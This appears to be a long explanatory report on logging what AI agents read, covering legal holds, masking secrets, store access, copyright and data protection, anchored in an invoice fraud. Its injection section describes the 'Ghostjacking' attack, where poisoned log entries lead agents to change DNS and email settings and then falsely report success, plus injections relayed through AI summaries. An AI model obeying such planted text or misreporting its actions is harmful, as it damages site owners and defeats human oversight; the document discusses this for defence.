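The firm with the wrongly paid invoice should start a hold no later than the day the supplier asks for its money. With EUR 18,400 in a stranger's account, it could hardly claim afterwards that it had not expected a dispute. The hold should cover:

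- the run's event log, bindings, full copies and outside timestamps;
- any other run that read the supplier's page or paid the same account;
- the version and settings of the agent's software, including the tool that extracted the page's text;
- the clerk's session and the original email with its headers.

On the first day, the firm should also ask the bank, the model provider and the supplier's hosting company to preserve what they have, because their deletion schedules are still running.

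Someone marks the run as held, and the deletion software then skips every item the run points to, including items shared with other runs. If a held run and another run read the same PDF, the PDF must stay even after the other run's records expire. The manager responsible for the agent should not be the person who starts the hold, because that manager may have reason to want some records deleted.

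A hold should have an owner and a review date, because firms easily forget to end one. They also should not use it as an excuse to keep every run the agent has made.

Write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date, protects held material from accidents and tampering. AWS recommends it for compliance logs. But if the firm locks everything for seven years at capture, it can't remove a password or private letter that the agent read by mistake. The firm can avoid most of that problem by starting with a short lock and extending it for held runs.

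### Passwords and confidential text

An agent that reads a mailbox may come across password reset links, salary letters and contracts, and one that writes code may open files containing access keys. The content store collects all of this from every run and may keep a copy of an email long after someone has deleted the original. Anyone who breaks into the store can search it much faster than they could search each employee's mailbox.

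Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* reports on an analysis of agent records that people had made public. The records contained real credentials, access tokens and personal information.

AWS recommends removing personal information before the logs reach storage, and calls this the only reliable place to do it. This makes sense for a log that many people can read, since they would all see the information otherwise. But a filter that masks bank account numbers would also mask the thief's account number in the logged copy of the supplier's page, and that number is the main evidence of what happened.

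An investigator rarely needs to know what a password was, so the recorder can replace passwords and access keys with a marker giving their type and position, and alert the owner to change them. It should still keep account numbers, names and the surrounding text, but in the restricted content store rather than the event log. Masking alters the copy, so the recorder should hash the original first and log each removal. The stored copy will not match that hash, which makes it slightly weaker evidence, but few disputes will depend on a masked password.

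### Injections that remain active in logs

On 9 August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference, Tenet Security demonstrated an attack that reaches an AI agent through security logs. In the main version, described in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, an attacker sends a website a request that contains an injection. Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of web traffic, blocks the request with its firewall and copies it word for word into a log. Later, an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The agent reads the injection, follows it and changes the settings that direct the website owner's web traffic and email, then reports that it has resolved the problem.

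Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that the attack worked in nine out of ten attempts against the coding agent Claude Code with Cloudflare's recommended configuration. Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and adds that the live demonstration used a different agent, Cursor. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly range from about 55% to more than 99%. Other models and configurations may give quite different results.

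Estimates of how many companies are exposed should also be treated with caution. Infosecurity Magazine opens by calling half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, vulnerable. This seems to be based on 42% of them using Cloudflare and 48% using Datadog, another product Tenet attacked. But a company can use either product without having an agent that reads its logs and has permission to change settings. Tenet identified 48 organisations with the exposed arrangement, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500, which is still serious. It also found more than 2,700 publicly visible Datadog keys that would let an outsider plant a false alert. Tenet sells protection against misbehaving agents, so it benefits from alarming numbers.

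A third version involved Sentry, which collects reports of software errors. Sentry's AI read an attacker's false report and presented the proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent trusted that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. A summary by a trusted AI can therefore pass on an injection while hiding where it came from.

The content store has the same weakness, because a good recorder preserves injections exactly. The event log isn't safe either, because an outsider may have written the email subjects, file names and web addresses in it. In the attack on Cline, for example, the injection was in the title of a GitHub issue.

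An AI assistant can also do damage without any tools. In *Poisoning the SOC*, also presented at DEF CON, Seymour warns that text in security logs can make an agent overlook an attack, pursue a false lead or fail to reach a conclusion. In the invoice case, the page might contain a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to report that the page contained only opening hours. The firm should therefore check an assistant's findings with an ordinary text search for the thief's account number, because instructions on the page cannot influence that search.

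### Access to the store

The recorder needs permission to add items but not to read or delete them, and the agent needs no access. An investigator should be able to open the runs in a particular case, but should need a second person's approval to open anything more. Staff who maintain the storage can do most of their work without seeing the contents.

Every time someone opens an item, the software should record who opened it, when and for which case. Birkholz and colleagues want an audit of access to the logs as well as the logs themselves. The firm should keep this record where the people it covers can't edit it. In a dispute, the record can help show that nobody had a chance to replace the supplier's page. The firm can also use it to spot an employee reading colleagues' emails out of curiosity.

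Encryption protects the copies if someone steals a disk or gains access to the storage account, provided the keys are kept elsewhere. It doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over an investigator's account, because the system will decrypt the files for that account. If each item has its own key, the firm can also destroy that key to make every copy of the item unreadable, including those in old backups.

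The store should label each external input as untrusted and display it as plain text, so that opening a page doesn't run its scripts or load its images. Any AI assistant that reads the page should also receive the label, but labels don't reliably change how models treat the text, and people lose them when they copy it. An analyst who pastes the hidden text into a support ticket may pass it to another agent that reads tickets and has permission to act. The firm should share a link to the stored item instead of pasting its text, and switch off any AI feature in its log software that reads content automatically.

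Tenet recommends blocking an agent's outgoing network connections by default and requiring a person to approve every command. It also advises companies never to let data become an instruction, which is more a goal than a method. Churchill (2026), in *The firewall blocked the attack*, proposes a more practical division: an agent may draft a change but can't approve it, and ordinary code outside the model enforces the rule. Reading logs and drafting a timeline can remain automatic. In the invoice investigation, an AI assistant could suggest that a run is harmless and its hold can end, but a person who has read the page would have to lift the hold.

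## Copyright in the captured material

Other people own the copyright in most of what the content store holds. Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy a text or image, so a firm that keeps full copies of web pages needs permission or a legal exception. No court in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom has ruled on a log kept to show what an AI agent read. The nearest rulings concern search engines, plagiarism checkers, office photocopies and chatbots.

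Copyright protects the way someone expresses something, not the facts, so the firm can record the thief's account number, the amount and the time of the visit without permission. The copyright risk comes from the rest of the page, which the firm keeps because it can't know in advance which line an investigator will need.

### Who makes the copy

Saving a page to disk makes a copy under American, EU and British law, but the three systems differ over copies that last only moments. In American law, a copy must exist for more than a transitory period. In Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings (2008), a federal appeals court held that a cable company's buffer, which kept each fragment of a programme for about a second, did not meet that test. The EU definition includes temporary and partial copies, as *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) sets out for the Court of Justice. The legal blog Verfassungsblog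 (2025) notes that, under the court's Infopaq judgment, even eleven words can be enough if they reflect originality. British law also treats transient electronic storage as copying.

The operator most likely makes the copies in the log, because it decides that the recorder will run and what it will save. The clerk asked for a payment and probably didn't know that a recorder existed. In the Cartoon Network case, customers told the cable company's servers which programmes to record, and the court held that the customers, not the company, made those recordings. By the same reasoning, a logging vendor that only stores what the operator sends is in a safer position than the operator. The vendor loses that advantage if it uses the pages for its own purposes, such as training a product that detects injections.

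In a related American case, Amazon sued Perplexity under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws over Perplexity's browser agent, which shops on Amazon for users. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the agent took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which never contacted Amazon directly.

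The judges decided who had accessed a computer, not who had copied a page, so the ruling doesn't protect a company that stores such screenshots. They also left open the possibility of a different result if an agent has more autonomy or the company's servers contact the site themselves. The invoice firm's fetch tool runs on the firm's own server and requests the supplier's page directly, so a court could easily find that the firm both accessed the site and copied the page.

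### Whether permission to read covers keeping

It almost certainly does for the email and the PDF, because someone who sends an invoice expects the customer to file it, and tax rules often require the customer to do so.

The copyright position of the supplier's web page is less clear. In Field v. Google (2006), a lawyer who had posted his own writing online sued Google for showing stored copies of his pages. He knew he could prevent this with a "noarchive" tag, a line in a page's code that asks search engines not to offer a stored copy, but chose not to use one. A federal judge in Nevada held that he had in effect given Google permission. The decision binds no other court, and it depended on a well-known convention between websites and search engines that has no equivalent for agents' logs.

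European law may be stricter. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers license chatbots to reuse their articles by making them freely accessible. A private log is a much milder use than a public chatbot's answer, but a firm would be unwise to assume that it may keep a copy of any page that is free to read.

### Fair use in the United States

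American courts can excuse copying as fair use. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* lists the four factors courts weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market or value.

A firm keeps pages in an evidence store to show what a machine received, which is a different purpose from the one they were published for, such as informing a supplier's customers. The closest precedent is A.V. v. iParadigms (2009), in which four school students sued the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin for keeping their essays. An appeals court ruled that this was fair use because the company stored the essays only to compare them with later ones, a purpose unrelated to what the students had expressed. No person would read most of those essays again, and the same is true of most pages in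 a content store.

Field v. Google also helps the firm. The judge found that Google had permission to copy the pages and that the copying was fair use, partly because a stored copy lets people see a page that has gone offline or how it has changed. An investigator needs the supplier's page for the same reasons. However, Google gave site owners an easy way to refuse, and few agent operators offer one.

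In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), by contrast, an appeals court held that a Texaco scientist's photocopying of eight journal articles was not fair use, in part because publishers already sold licences for such photocopying. The scientist had filed most of the copies in case they became useful. A firm that lets staff browse the store for useful articles, or lets its agent reread old copies instead of fetching pages again, would look much more like Texaco than Turnitin.

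The nature of the works varies. Price lists and pages of bank details are factual, which favours the firm, but agents also read journalism, market research and photographs. The amount copied is usually the whole page. Courts have accepted complete copies where the purpose required them, as in Authors Guild v. Google (2015), where Google scanned millions of whole books so that people could search them and see short snippets. An investigator needs the whole page because a hidden instruction could be anywhere on it.

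The effect on the market is the firm's best argument, since a stored page that nobody opens doesn't replace a visit to the supplier's site or a newspaper subscription. In the Google case, the court also considered whether hackers might steal the scans and was satisfied with Google's security. Giving half the company access to the store would therefore weaken the firm's legal argument as well as its security. The market argument is also weaker for databases whose owners sell archiving rights, because the firm would be taking something it could have bought.

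The firm has a stronger copyright defense once a dispute begins. In Bond v. Blum (2003), a custody case, the father's lawyers introduced as evidence an unpublished autobiographical manuscript by the mother's new husband. An appeals court found fair use because the lawyers wanted the manuscript for the facts it contained, not for its expression. The ruling covers copies made for a particular case, but it doesn't settle whether a firm may keep thousands of pages because one might matter later.

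A locked store of ordinary web pages with a fixed deletion date has a good fair use defence. If the defence failed, a court could award between $750 and $30,000 for each work registered in time with the US Copyright Office, without proof of loss, and more for wilful infringement. A thousand such news articles would cost at least $750,000 if the court counted each as a separate work. The supplier is unlikely to have registered its bank details page, so these damages probably wouldn't apply to it.

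### American AI cases in 2025 and 2026

Two 2025 rulings on training language models also dealt with how the developers had obtained the books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a judge held that Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought was fair use, as Fenwick's *Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use* explains. The judge did not extend fair use to the pirated books that Anthropic had collected for a permanent library, and the class of authors settled. An evidence store also keeps whole works, but it differs from that library if the agent reached every page lawfully and the firm deletes pages on schedule.

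The judge in Kadrey v. Meta thought the real harm from training was "market dilution", a flood of new works competing with the originals, although the plaintiffs had not proved it. A log produces no competing works unless the firm trains a model on it.

In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence (February 2025), a judge rejected Ross's fair use defense. Ross, a legal research company, had used material copied from Westlaw, a rival legal database, to train its own product. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* reports that the judge found Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw adds to court decisions. Ross appealed. A firm that keeps pages as evidence isn't building a rival to their publishers, but it could be if it later turned the stored pages into a research tool.

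The cases on retrieval, where an AI system fetches articles to answer a question, are closer to what agents do. News publishers sued the AI company Cohere over answers that included whole articles, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* reports that on 13 November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the disputed claims, including the one about summaries. The decision only allows the publishers to try to prove their case.

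Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* reports rulings on motions to dismiss in three such cases. Judges had disagreed on whether AI summaries resemble the articles too closely, and none had reached fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), dated 31 August, still listed both the Cohere case and Dow Jones's suit against Perplexity among 139 copyright suits against AI companies. These publishers complain mainly about what users see. Users don't see an agent's logs, so even a clear win for the publishers might not settle whether a firm may keep the pages its agent retrieved.

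### Three exceptions in the European Union

EU law has no general fair use defence. A copier has to fit a specific exception, and three are worth testing.

The exception for temporary copies covers a copy that is transient or incidental, is an essential part of a technical process, has no independent economic significance, and serves only a lawful use or a transmission by an intermediary. In 2014 the Court of Justice accepted that the copies a browser makes while someone reads a website can qualify. The copy of the supplier's page in the agent's context may qualify too, if the software discards it when the run ends. The log copy doesn't qualify, even with automatic deletion after 90 days. The court held in Infopaq that a transient copy may last only as long as the technical process requires, and a recorder saves the page so that it will outlast that process.

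The exception for text and data mining covers automated analysis of text and data "in order to generate information". A firm may copy works for this purpose if it has lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right to mine them. It may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. A firm that only stores pages is not mining them. But if its software searches them every night for newly discovered injection phrases, or for account numbers that have appeared in a fraud, that is automated analysis, and the firm would have a reasonable argument for keeping the pages while the searches remain useful.

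Szpunar reads this exception broadly enough to cover most training of language models, which gives the argument some support. He would also accept several forms of opt-out. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that these include robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid, and possibly a site's written terms, if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

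The exception for judicial and administrative proceedings fits the purpose best, but it applies too late to cover routine recording. EU law lets member states allow copying to ensure that such proceedings run properly, and each country has its own wording. Germany, for example, allows individual copies for use before a court, an arbitral tribunal or a public authority. That would probably cover copying the supplier's page for a judge, but it is hard to extend to every page the agent read in a year, when nobody expected a dispute about any of them.

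In BY v CX (2020), a party to a Swedish lawsuit had sent the Swedish court, as evidence, a page containing a photograph from the other side's website. The Court of Justice held that this did not communicate the photograph to the public, because only the Swedish court and others involved in the case would receive it. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the party could have stored the page for months beforehand.

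A routine log therefore does not clearly fall within any of the three exceptions. The firm's safest basis in the EU is permission, express or implied. A logging duty under the AI Act might help explain why the firm made a copy, but the Act contains no copyright exception for logs.

### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case at the Court of Justice concerns a July 2023 article by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, reporting that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Rijo reports that the answer described a 25-metre-long pool and public opposition to the project, neither of which was in the article. Like Company is suing under a separate EU right that protects press publishers against certain online uses, not under copyright.

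Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), lists two circumstances that determine whether a chatbot's use of an article falls under the publisher's reproduction right. One is unlawful access, for example by getting around a paywall. The other is an answer that reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. In the opinion, the chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective countermeasures.

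The opinion does not bind the judges. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation after a hearing in March.

If the judges agree with Szpunar, retrieving an openly available article and reporting only its facts would generally be lawful under the press right. Szpunar also treats the technical copies that retrieval may involve as legally relevant or freely permitted, depending on the circumstances. Those copies are made to produce an answer, so keeping a copy in a content store for 12 months raises a different question, and ordinary copyright would still apply to the article and its photographs.

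The case also shows why a publisher might want such logs kept. The two sides are arguing about an answer with invented details, and Szpunar has to presume that Gemini used Like Company's articles. A record of what entered the model's context would show whether Gemini received the dolphin article.

### The United Kingdom

British law gives a commercial firm less freedom to copy than American law does. It has an exception for temporary copies much like the EU's, but its exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a firm checking its own payments can't use it. Copyright law also allows anything done for the purposes of judicial proceedings, which should protect the copy the firm gives its lawyers after the supplier complains. No British court has decided whether that exception also covers a log made before anyone expected a claim, so the firm again depends mainly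 on permission for routine logging.

### Site terms, paywalls and no-archive signals

A firm that complies with copyright law can still break a contract, because many sites' terms forbid automated visits or stored copies. Whether those terms bind the firm depends largely on whether it accepted them. Registering an account is strong evidence of acceptance, unlike an unclicked link to the terms at the bottom of a page. An agent that ticks an "I agree" box can also bind its operator, since most American states recognise contracts formed by software even when no person reviewed the terms. The recorder should save the terms with the page, because the firm may need to know what its agent agreed to.

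American courts disagree about how far website terms can restrict the use of a site. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a judge dismissed claims over the scraping of public posts, partly because X was trying to use contract to control copying that federal copyright law leaves others to control. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity expressly left contract claims open, and Cooley advises site owners to consider them.

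A site owner may also ask for deletion. *Amazon Wins Injunction Blocking AI Shopping Agent, Orders Customer Data Deletion*, from the investor news service Rallies, reports that a lower court's March injunction gave Perplexity seven days to delete data obtained from Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction, but a similar order against another operator could require it to delete evidence an investigator needs.

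Paywalls and logins need more caution because getting around one can be unlawful even if the copying would have been fair. In the US, a separate law forbids breaking technical controls on access to copyrighted works. EU law has a similar ban, and unlawful access is one of the two circumstances in Szpunar's test. An agent that meets a block should stop and record the refusal. It should also identify itself honestly. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block its agent, and Amazon sued.

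Licensed databases are the material most likely to cause a dispute, because the owner knows who the customer is, can see how much it downloads, and has a signed contract. Such contracts often limit storage and require deletion when the subscription ends. EU law also protects many databases against the extraction of a substantial part, even if the entries are only facts. An agent that looks up one company at a time takes little on each visit, but a year of its logs could contain a large share of the database.

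No-archive signals are requests, and their legal force is uncertain. The webpage of Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* carries the "noarchive" tag, but an agent may read the article and its operator may log it without anyone noticing the tag. The tag was designed for search engines that show stored pages to the public, and no court has applied it to a private log. In December 2025 a New York judge held, in Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI, that robots.txt is not a technical access control because it is a request that crawlers can ignore. In the EU, robots.txt may validly reserve the owner's rights against data mining. Cornelißen mentions a new shared signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect, but it covers only training.

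It is sensible to record any such signal with the page and to keep less of the page. Ignoring the signal would weaken the firm's claim that it had implied permission, which is its main defence in Europe.

### Full copies, excerpts, hashes and references

| What the firm keeps | Is it a copy in law? | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Yes | Copyright, database rights and contract |
| Excerpt around the relevant passage | Often, though many short factual passages are unprotected | Much lower, but not zero in the EU |
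| Hash | Almost certainly not, because nobody can read the page from it | The brief copy needed to compute it, and any contract that forbids automated visits |
| Reference | No, an address is a fact | Any contract that forbids automated visits |

Hashes and references are the safest choices legally, but they are weak evidence without the page. An excerpt is a useful compromise. When the agent is about to pay, the software can search the run's inputs for the account number and save 500 characters on either side of each match, or about 170 words per match. In the invoice case, this would preserve the thief's number and probably the instruction to use it.

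An excerpt that long can still infringe copyright in the EU, where eleven words may be enough. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argue that AI summaries which paraphrase within "very short extracts" fall outside the press publishers' right. That right expressly excludes such extracts, but ordinary copyright has no equivalent rule. Still, the thief who wrote the hidden text is very unlikely to sue, and few other owners would sue over a paragraph of bank details in a locked store.

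Excerpts can also omit evidence. If one line on the page contained the account number and another, far below it, contained an instruction for the agent to skip the usual checks, the software would save only the first. An investigator might then mistake an injection for misleading content. The firm should therefore keep a full copy at first and reduce it to an excerpt and a hash later, when an undiscovered incident is less likely.

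### Lowering the exposure

For the invoice firm, the following procedure would keep most of the evidence at a modest legal risk:

1. When the recorder saves an item, it notes whether someone sent it to the firm, the agent found it on the open web, or it came from behind a login, along with any no-archive or data-mining signal.
2. The firm asks suppliers of licensed databases for a clause that allows it to keep what its agents read for security and audit. One sentence in a contract is worth more than any of the exceptions.
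3. Only investigators can open the store. It doesn't feed the company's search engine, and agents can't use it as a cache.
4. Nobody trains a model on the material. The contract with the logging vendor forbids this too.
5. Full copies expire on the normal schedule. For licensed pages and pages with a no-archive signal, the software cuts them down to an excerpt and a hash after 90 days, even if the agent made a payment.
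6. After an incident, the firm keeps the full copies from the affected runs until the dispute ends, and gives outsiders excerpts unless they need the whole page.

Before anyone challenges it, the firm should write down why it keeps the pages. Courts look at what a copier does with its copies, and a policy that staff have followed for a year is better evidence of purpose than a lawyer's explanation afterwards. The firm should also assume that a publisher may see the log. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A log that showed an agent repeatedly bypassing paywalls would be strong evidence for the publisher.

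If an owner asks the firm to delete a page, the firm can usually agree and keep a hash of it. If the page is under a legal hold, the firm should explain that it needs the page as evidence, keep it locked, and offer to delete it when the dispute is over.

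## Other people's personal data in the captured material

Data protection law, unlike copyright, concerns the people a page is about rather than whoever wrote it, and it covers plain facts such as names and account numbers. If the supplier's bookkeeper mentions in an email that the invoice is late because a colleague was in hospital, the firm's content store will hold information about that colleague's health.

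A user's own prompts raise fewer difficulties, because the clerk knows that the firm uses an agent, decides what to type and can ask how long the firm keeps it. The bookkeeper was writing to a customer and probably doesn't know that software read the email. The colleague never contacted the firm. The firm can't warn such people in advance or offer them a choice, because it learns of them only when the agent reads about them.

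### The firm's duties under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers information about any identifiable living person. This includes a sole trader's account number but generally not a company's, so the number of the account that received the EUR 18,400 is personal data if a person holds it. The UK has kept much the same rules since leaving the EU.

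The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, has most of the duties. The firm is the controller here because it chose to record what its agent reads. A logging vendor that only stores the records on the firm's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. A model provider can be a processor when it answers the firm's requests and a controller for any copies it keeps for its own purposes, such as detecting abuse.

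The firm, as controller, needs a legal basis for recording this data. Consent is impractical, since the firm doesn't know whose data the agent will find. A firm under the AI Act's logging rules could cite a legal obligation for the events it must log, but probably not for full copies of everything the agent reads. Otherwise, the firm has to rely on legitimate interest.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. Its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping list three conditions for relying on legitimate interest (EDPB, 2026): the controller or someone else has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The guidelines are about collecting data to train generative AI, but the same conditions apply to agents' logs.

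The firm has a good case for the invoice run. The GDPR gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest, and neither a hash nor an address could have revealed the wording of the hidden text. People who send invoices also expect customers to file them. The case is weaker for a run that only summarises newsletters, where a mistake would do little harm. It is weakest for the colleague, who would hardly expect a customer's computer to keep a note of a hospital stay for 12 months. The firm can strengthen its case by locking the store, setting a fixed deletion date and, as the EDPB suggests to scrapers, leaving out certain categories of data from the start. People can also object, and the firm must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds that override theirs or needs the data for a legal claim.

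Data minimisation means processing no more personal data than the purpose requires. The firm can do most of this before the recorder runs, by limiting what the agent can open. If the agent can open only the mailbox for suppliers' invoices, the recorder won't store salary letters from other mailboxes. Recording less than the model received is riskier, because the omitted text might include a prompt injection.

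Health data is one of the GDPR's special categories, along with data on religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects. The GDPR forbids processing such data unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. There is an exception for legal claims, but nobody has a claim yet when the agent reads the email. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cite a ruling, in a case brought by Meta, that a mixed dataset counts as sensitive as a whole if the controller can't process its parts separately. One sentence about a hospital could therefore bring the whole email under this prohibition.

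In GC v CNIL (2019), the Court of Justice held that the ban applies to search engines only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means when somebody asks for a link to be removed. The firm could argue that its recorder is in a similar position, because the firm can't know in advance what a page will contain, but this argument is untested. It would be safer to mask obvious health details before storage and delete any others as soon as someone notices them.

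A controller that obtains someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month. Telling everyone named on every page the agent reads would be unworkable, and the firm would have to collect more data just to find their addresses. The GDPR waives individual notice where giving it would take disproportionate effort. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, scrapers that rely on this exception must still publish a detailed notice and help people exercise their rights. The invoice firm's notice should explain that its agents read mail and websites, how long it keeps the copies and who receives them. The firm can send the bookkeeper a link to the notice when it replies to the email.

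Anyone can also ask for a copy of the data the firm holds about them, and the firm usually has a month to answer. A firm that keeps full copies can search them for the person's name, after running text recognition on any screenshots, but one that keeps only hashes of pages has nothing to search. The firm must protect other people's details in the copy it provides. It can't refuse merely because the requester is preparing a lawsuit. In FT v DW (2023), the Court of Justice upheld a patient's right to a free copy of medical records even though the patient wanted them for a claim against a dentist.

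### Whether hashing removes the problem

Firms sometimes treat a hash as harmless because nobody can run the function backwards. An attacker doesn't need to. A German account number in the international IBAN format consists of a country code, two check digits, an eight-digit bank code and a ten-digit account number. Someone who knows the bank has to guess only the last ten digits, because the check digits follow from the rest. A machine that tries 10⁹ numbers a second gets through every candidate in

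10¹⁰ / 10⁹ = 10 seconds.

If the attacker knows only that the bank is one of 5,000, the search takes just under 14 hours. The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines list easily reversible pseudonyms as one of the simple cases where data is clearly not anonymous.

A long, unique page is far harder to guess from its hash, because the attacker must get every character right. But this helps only if the attacker doesn't already know most of the text. If the attacker has the supplier's standard invoice and lacks only the account number, there are again 10¹⁰ candidates. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so a 10-kilobyte document takes about 157 times as long to hash as a bare number, and the whole search takes 26 minutes.

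A firm that masks a ten-digit account number in a stored page but logs a plain hash of the original page can accidentally leave the number recoverable. Anyone who obtains both can guess the missing digits and check each guess against the hash. Masked passwords have the same weakness if they are short or common.

A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret. The usual construction is HMAC:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)).

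Here m is the account number, K is the secret key, H is SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings. The fixed patterns opad and ipad turn K into two different values, one for each pass. An outsider can't test guesses at the account number without K, and a random 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many to try. But anyone who steals K can run the ten-second search, so the firm must store K separately from the log.

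PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that the EDPB considers it generally insufficient to use hashes without a key or secret salt on a public blockchain, and treats even a keyed hash as personal data. A firm's private log has far fewer readers, so the risk is smaller. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the regulators for not explaining when hashing might amount to anonymisation.

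While the firm has the page, it can connect the hash to the people named on it, so it should treat the hash as personal data. After it deletes the page, it can reasonably argue that the hash of a long text no longer identifies anyone. That argument is weaker if the supplier has a matching backup, which is also when the hash is most useful as evidence.

### EDPS v SRB

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The leading case followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation, and asked for their comments. It replaced the names with codes that only it could match to people, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

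Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that decision, but on 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the ruling:

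- a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it;
- pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for a recipient;
- the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects their data.

The case arose under a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does.

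Suppose the firm replaces all names and account numbers in its records with codes and sends the coded records to its logging vendor. The vendor can't identify anyone, but the EDPB's anonymisation guidelines say a processor has to judge whether data is personal from the controller's perspective. The firm is the controller and can identify the people, so the data is personal for the vendor too. The firm must also mention the vendor, or at least that kind of recipient, in its privacy notice.

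If an independent researcher studies injections for their own purposes, whether the records are personal data would be judged from the researcher's perspective. Removing the names may still not be enough. The EDPB counts a web search, or hiring someone with the right skills, among the means a recipient might use to identify a person, and does not consider a contractual promise equivalent to a legal ban. If the researcher can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find the bookkeeper's name on the supplier's page, the record is still personal data. A timestamping authority that receives only the final hash of the log has no realistic way to identify anybody.

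These guidelines are a draft for consultation. The EDPB took a stricter position in its January 2025 draft on pseudonymisation, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* shows that it was still gathering views on that draft after the ruling.

### The proposed new definition of personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under its new definition of personal data, if an organisation can't identify the person that information relates to, the information would not count as personal data for that organisation just because someone else can identify them. The EDPB and EDPS objected that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates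 revised GDPR definition*.

Member state governments rejected the change. Their October 2026 negotiating position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Under a compromise text from September, the GDPR would have stated that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, as Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*.

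Negotiations between the governments and the European Parliament can't start until Parliament has agreed its own position. In *Ranking*, the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 privacy amendments there. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition that includes the French human rights group LDH was still appealing to legislators on 19 November not to sacrifice citizens' rights. The current definition therefore still applies. The invoice firm has little to gain from either version, because it holds the original emails and pages and can identify the people in them.

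### When the account number is the evidence

The number of the account that received the stolen money is the firm's main evidence. It is also personal data if the account belongs to an individual, who may be the thief, somebody who lent the thief the account, or a victim of identity theft. If the firm deletes the number, it can no longer match the page to the payment, but keeping it links a possibly innocent person to a fraud. The firm should label it "account that received the money" rather than "fraudster's account", because the second label may be wrong and the GDPR has stricter rules for data about criminal offences.

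Once the supplier complains on 11 June, the firm can keep the number and the text around it, even if the account holder asks for their deletion. The right to erasure does not apply to data the firm needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. The firm has no such reason to keep the sentence about the hospital.

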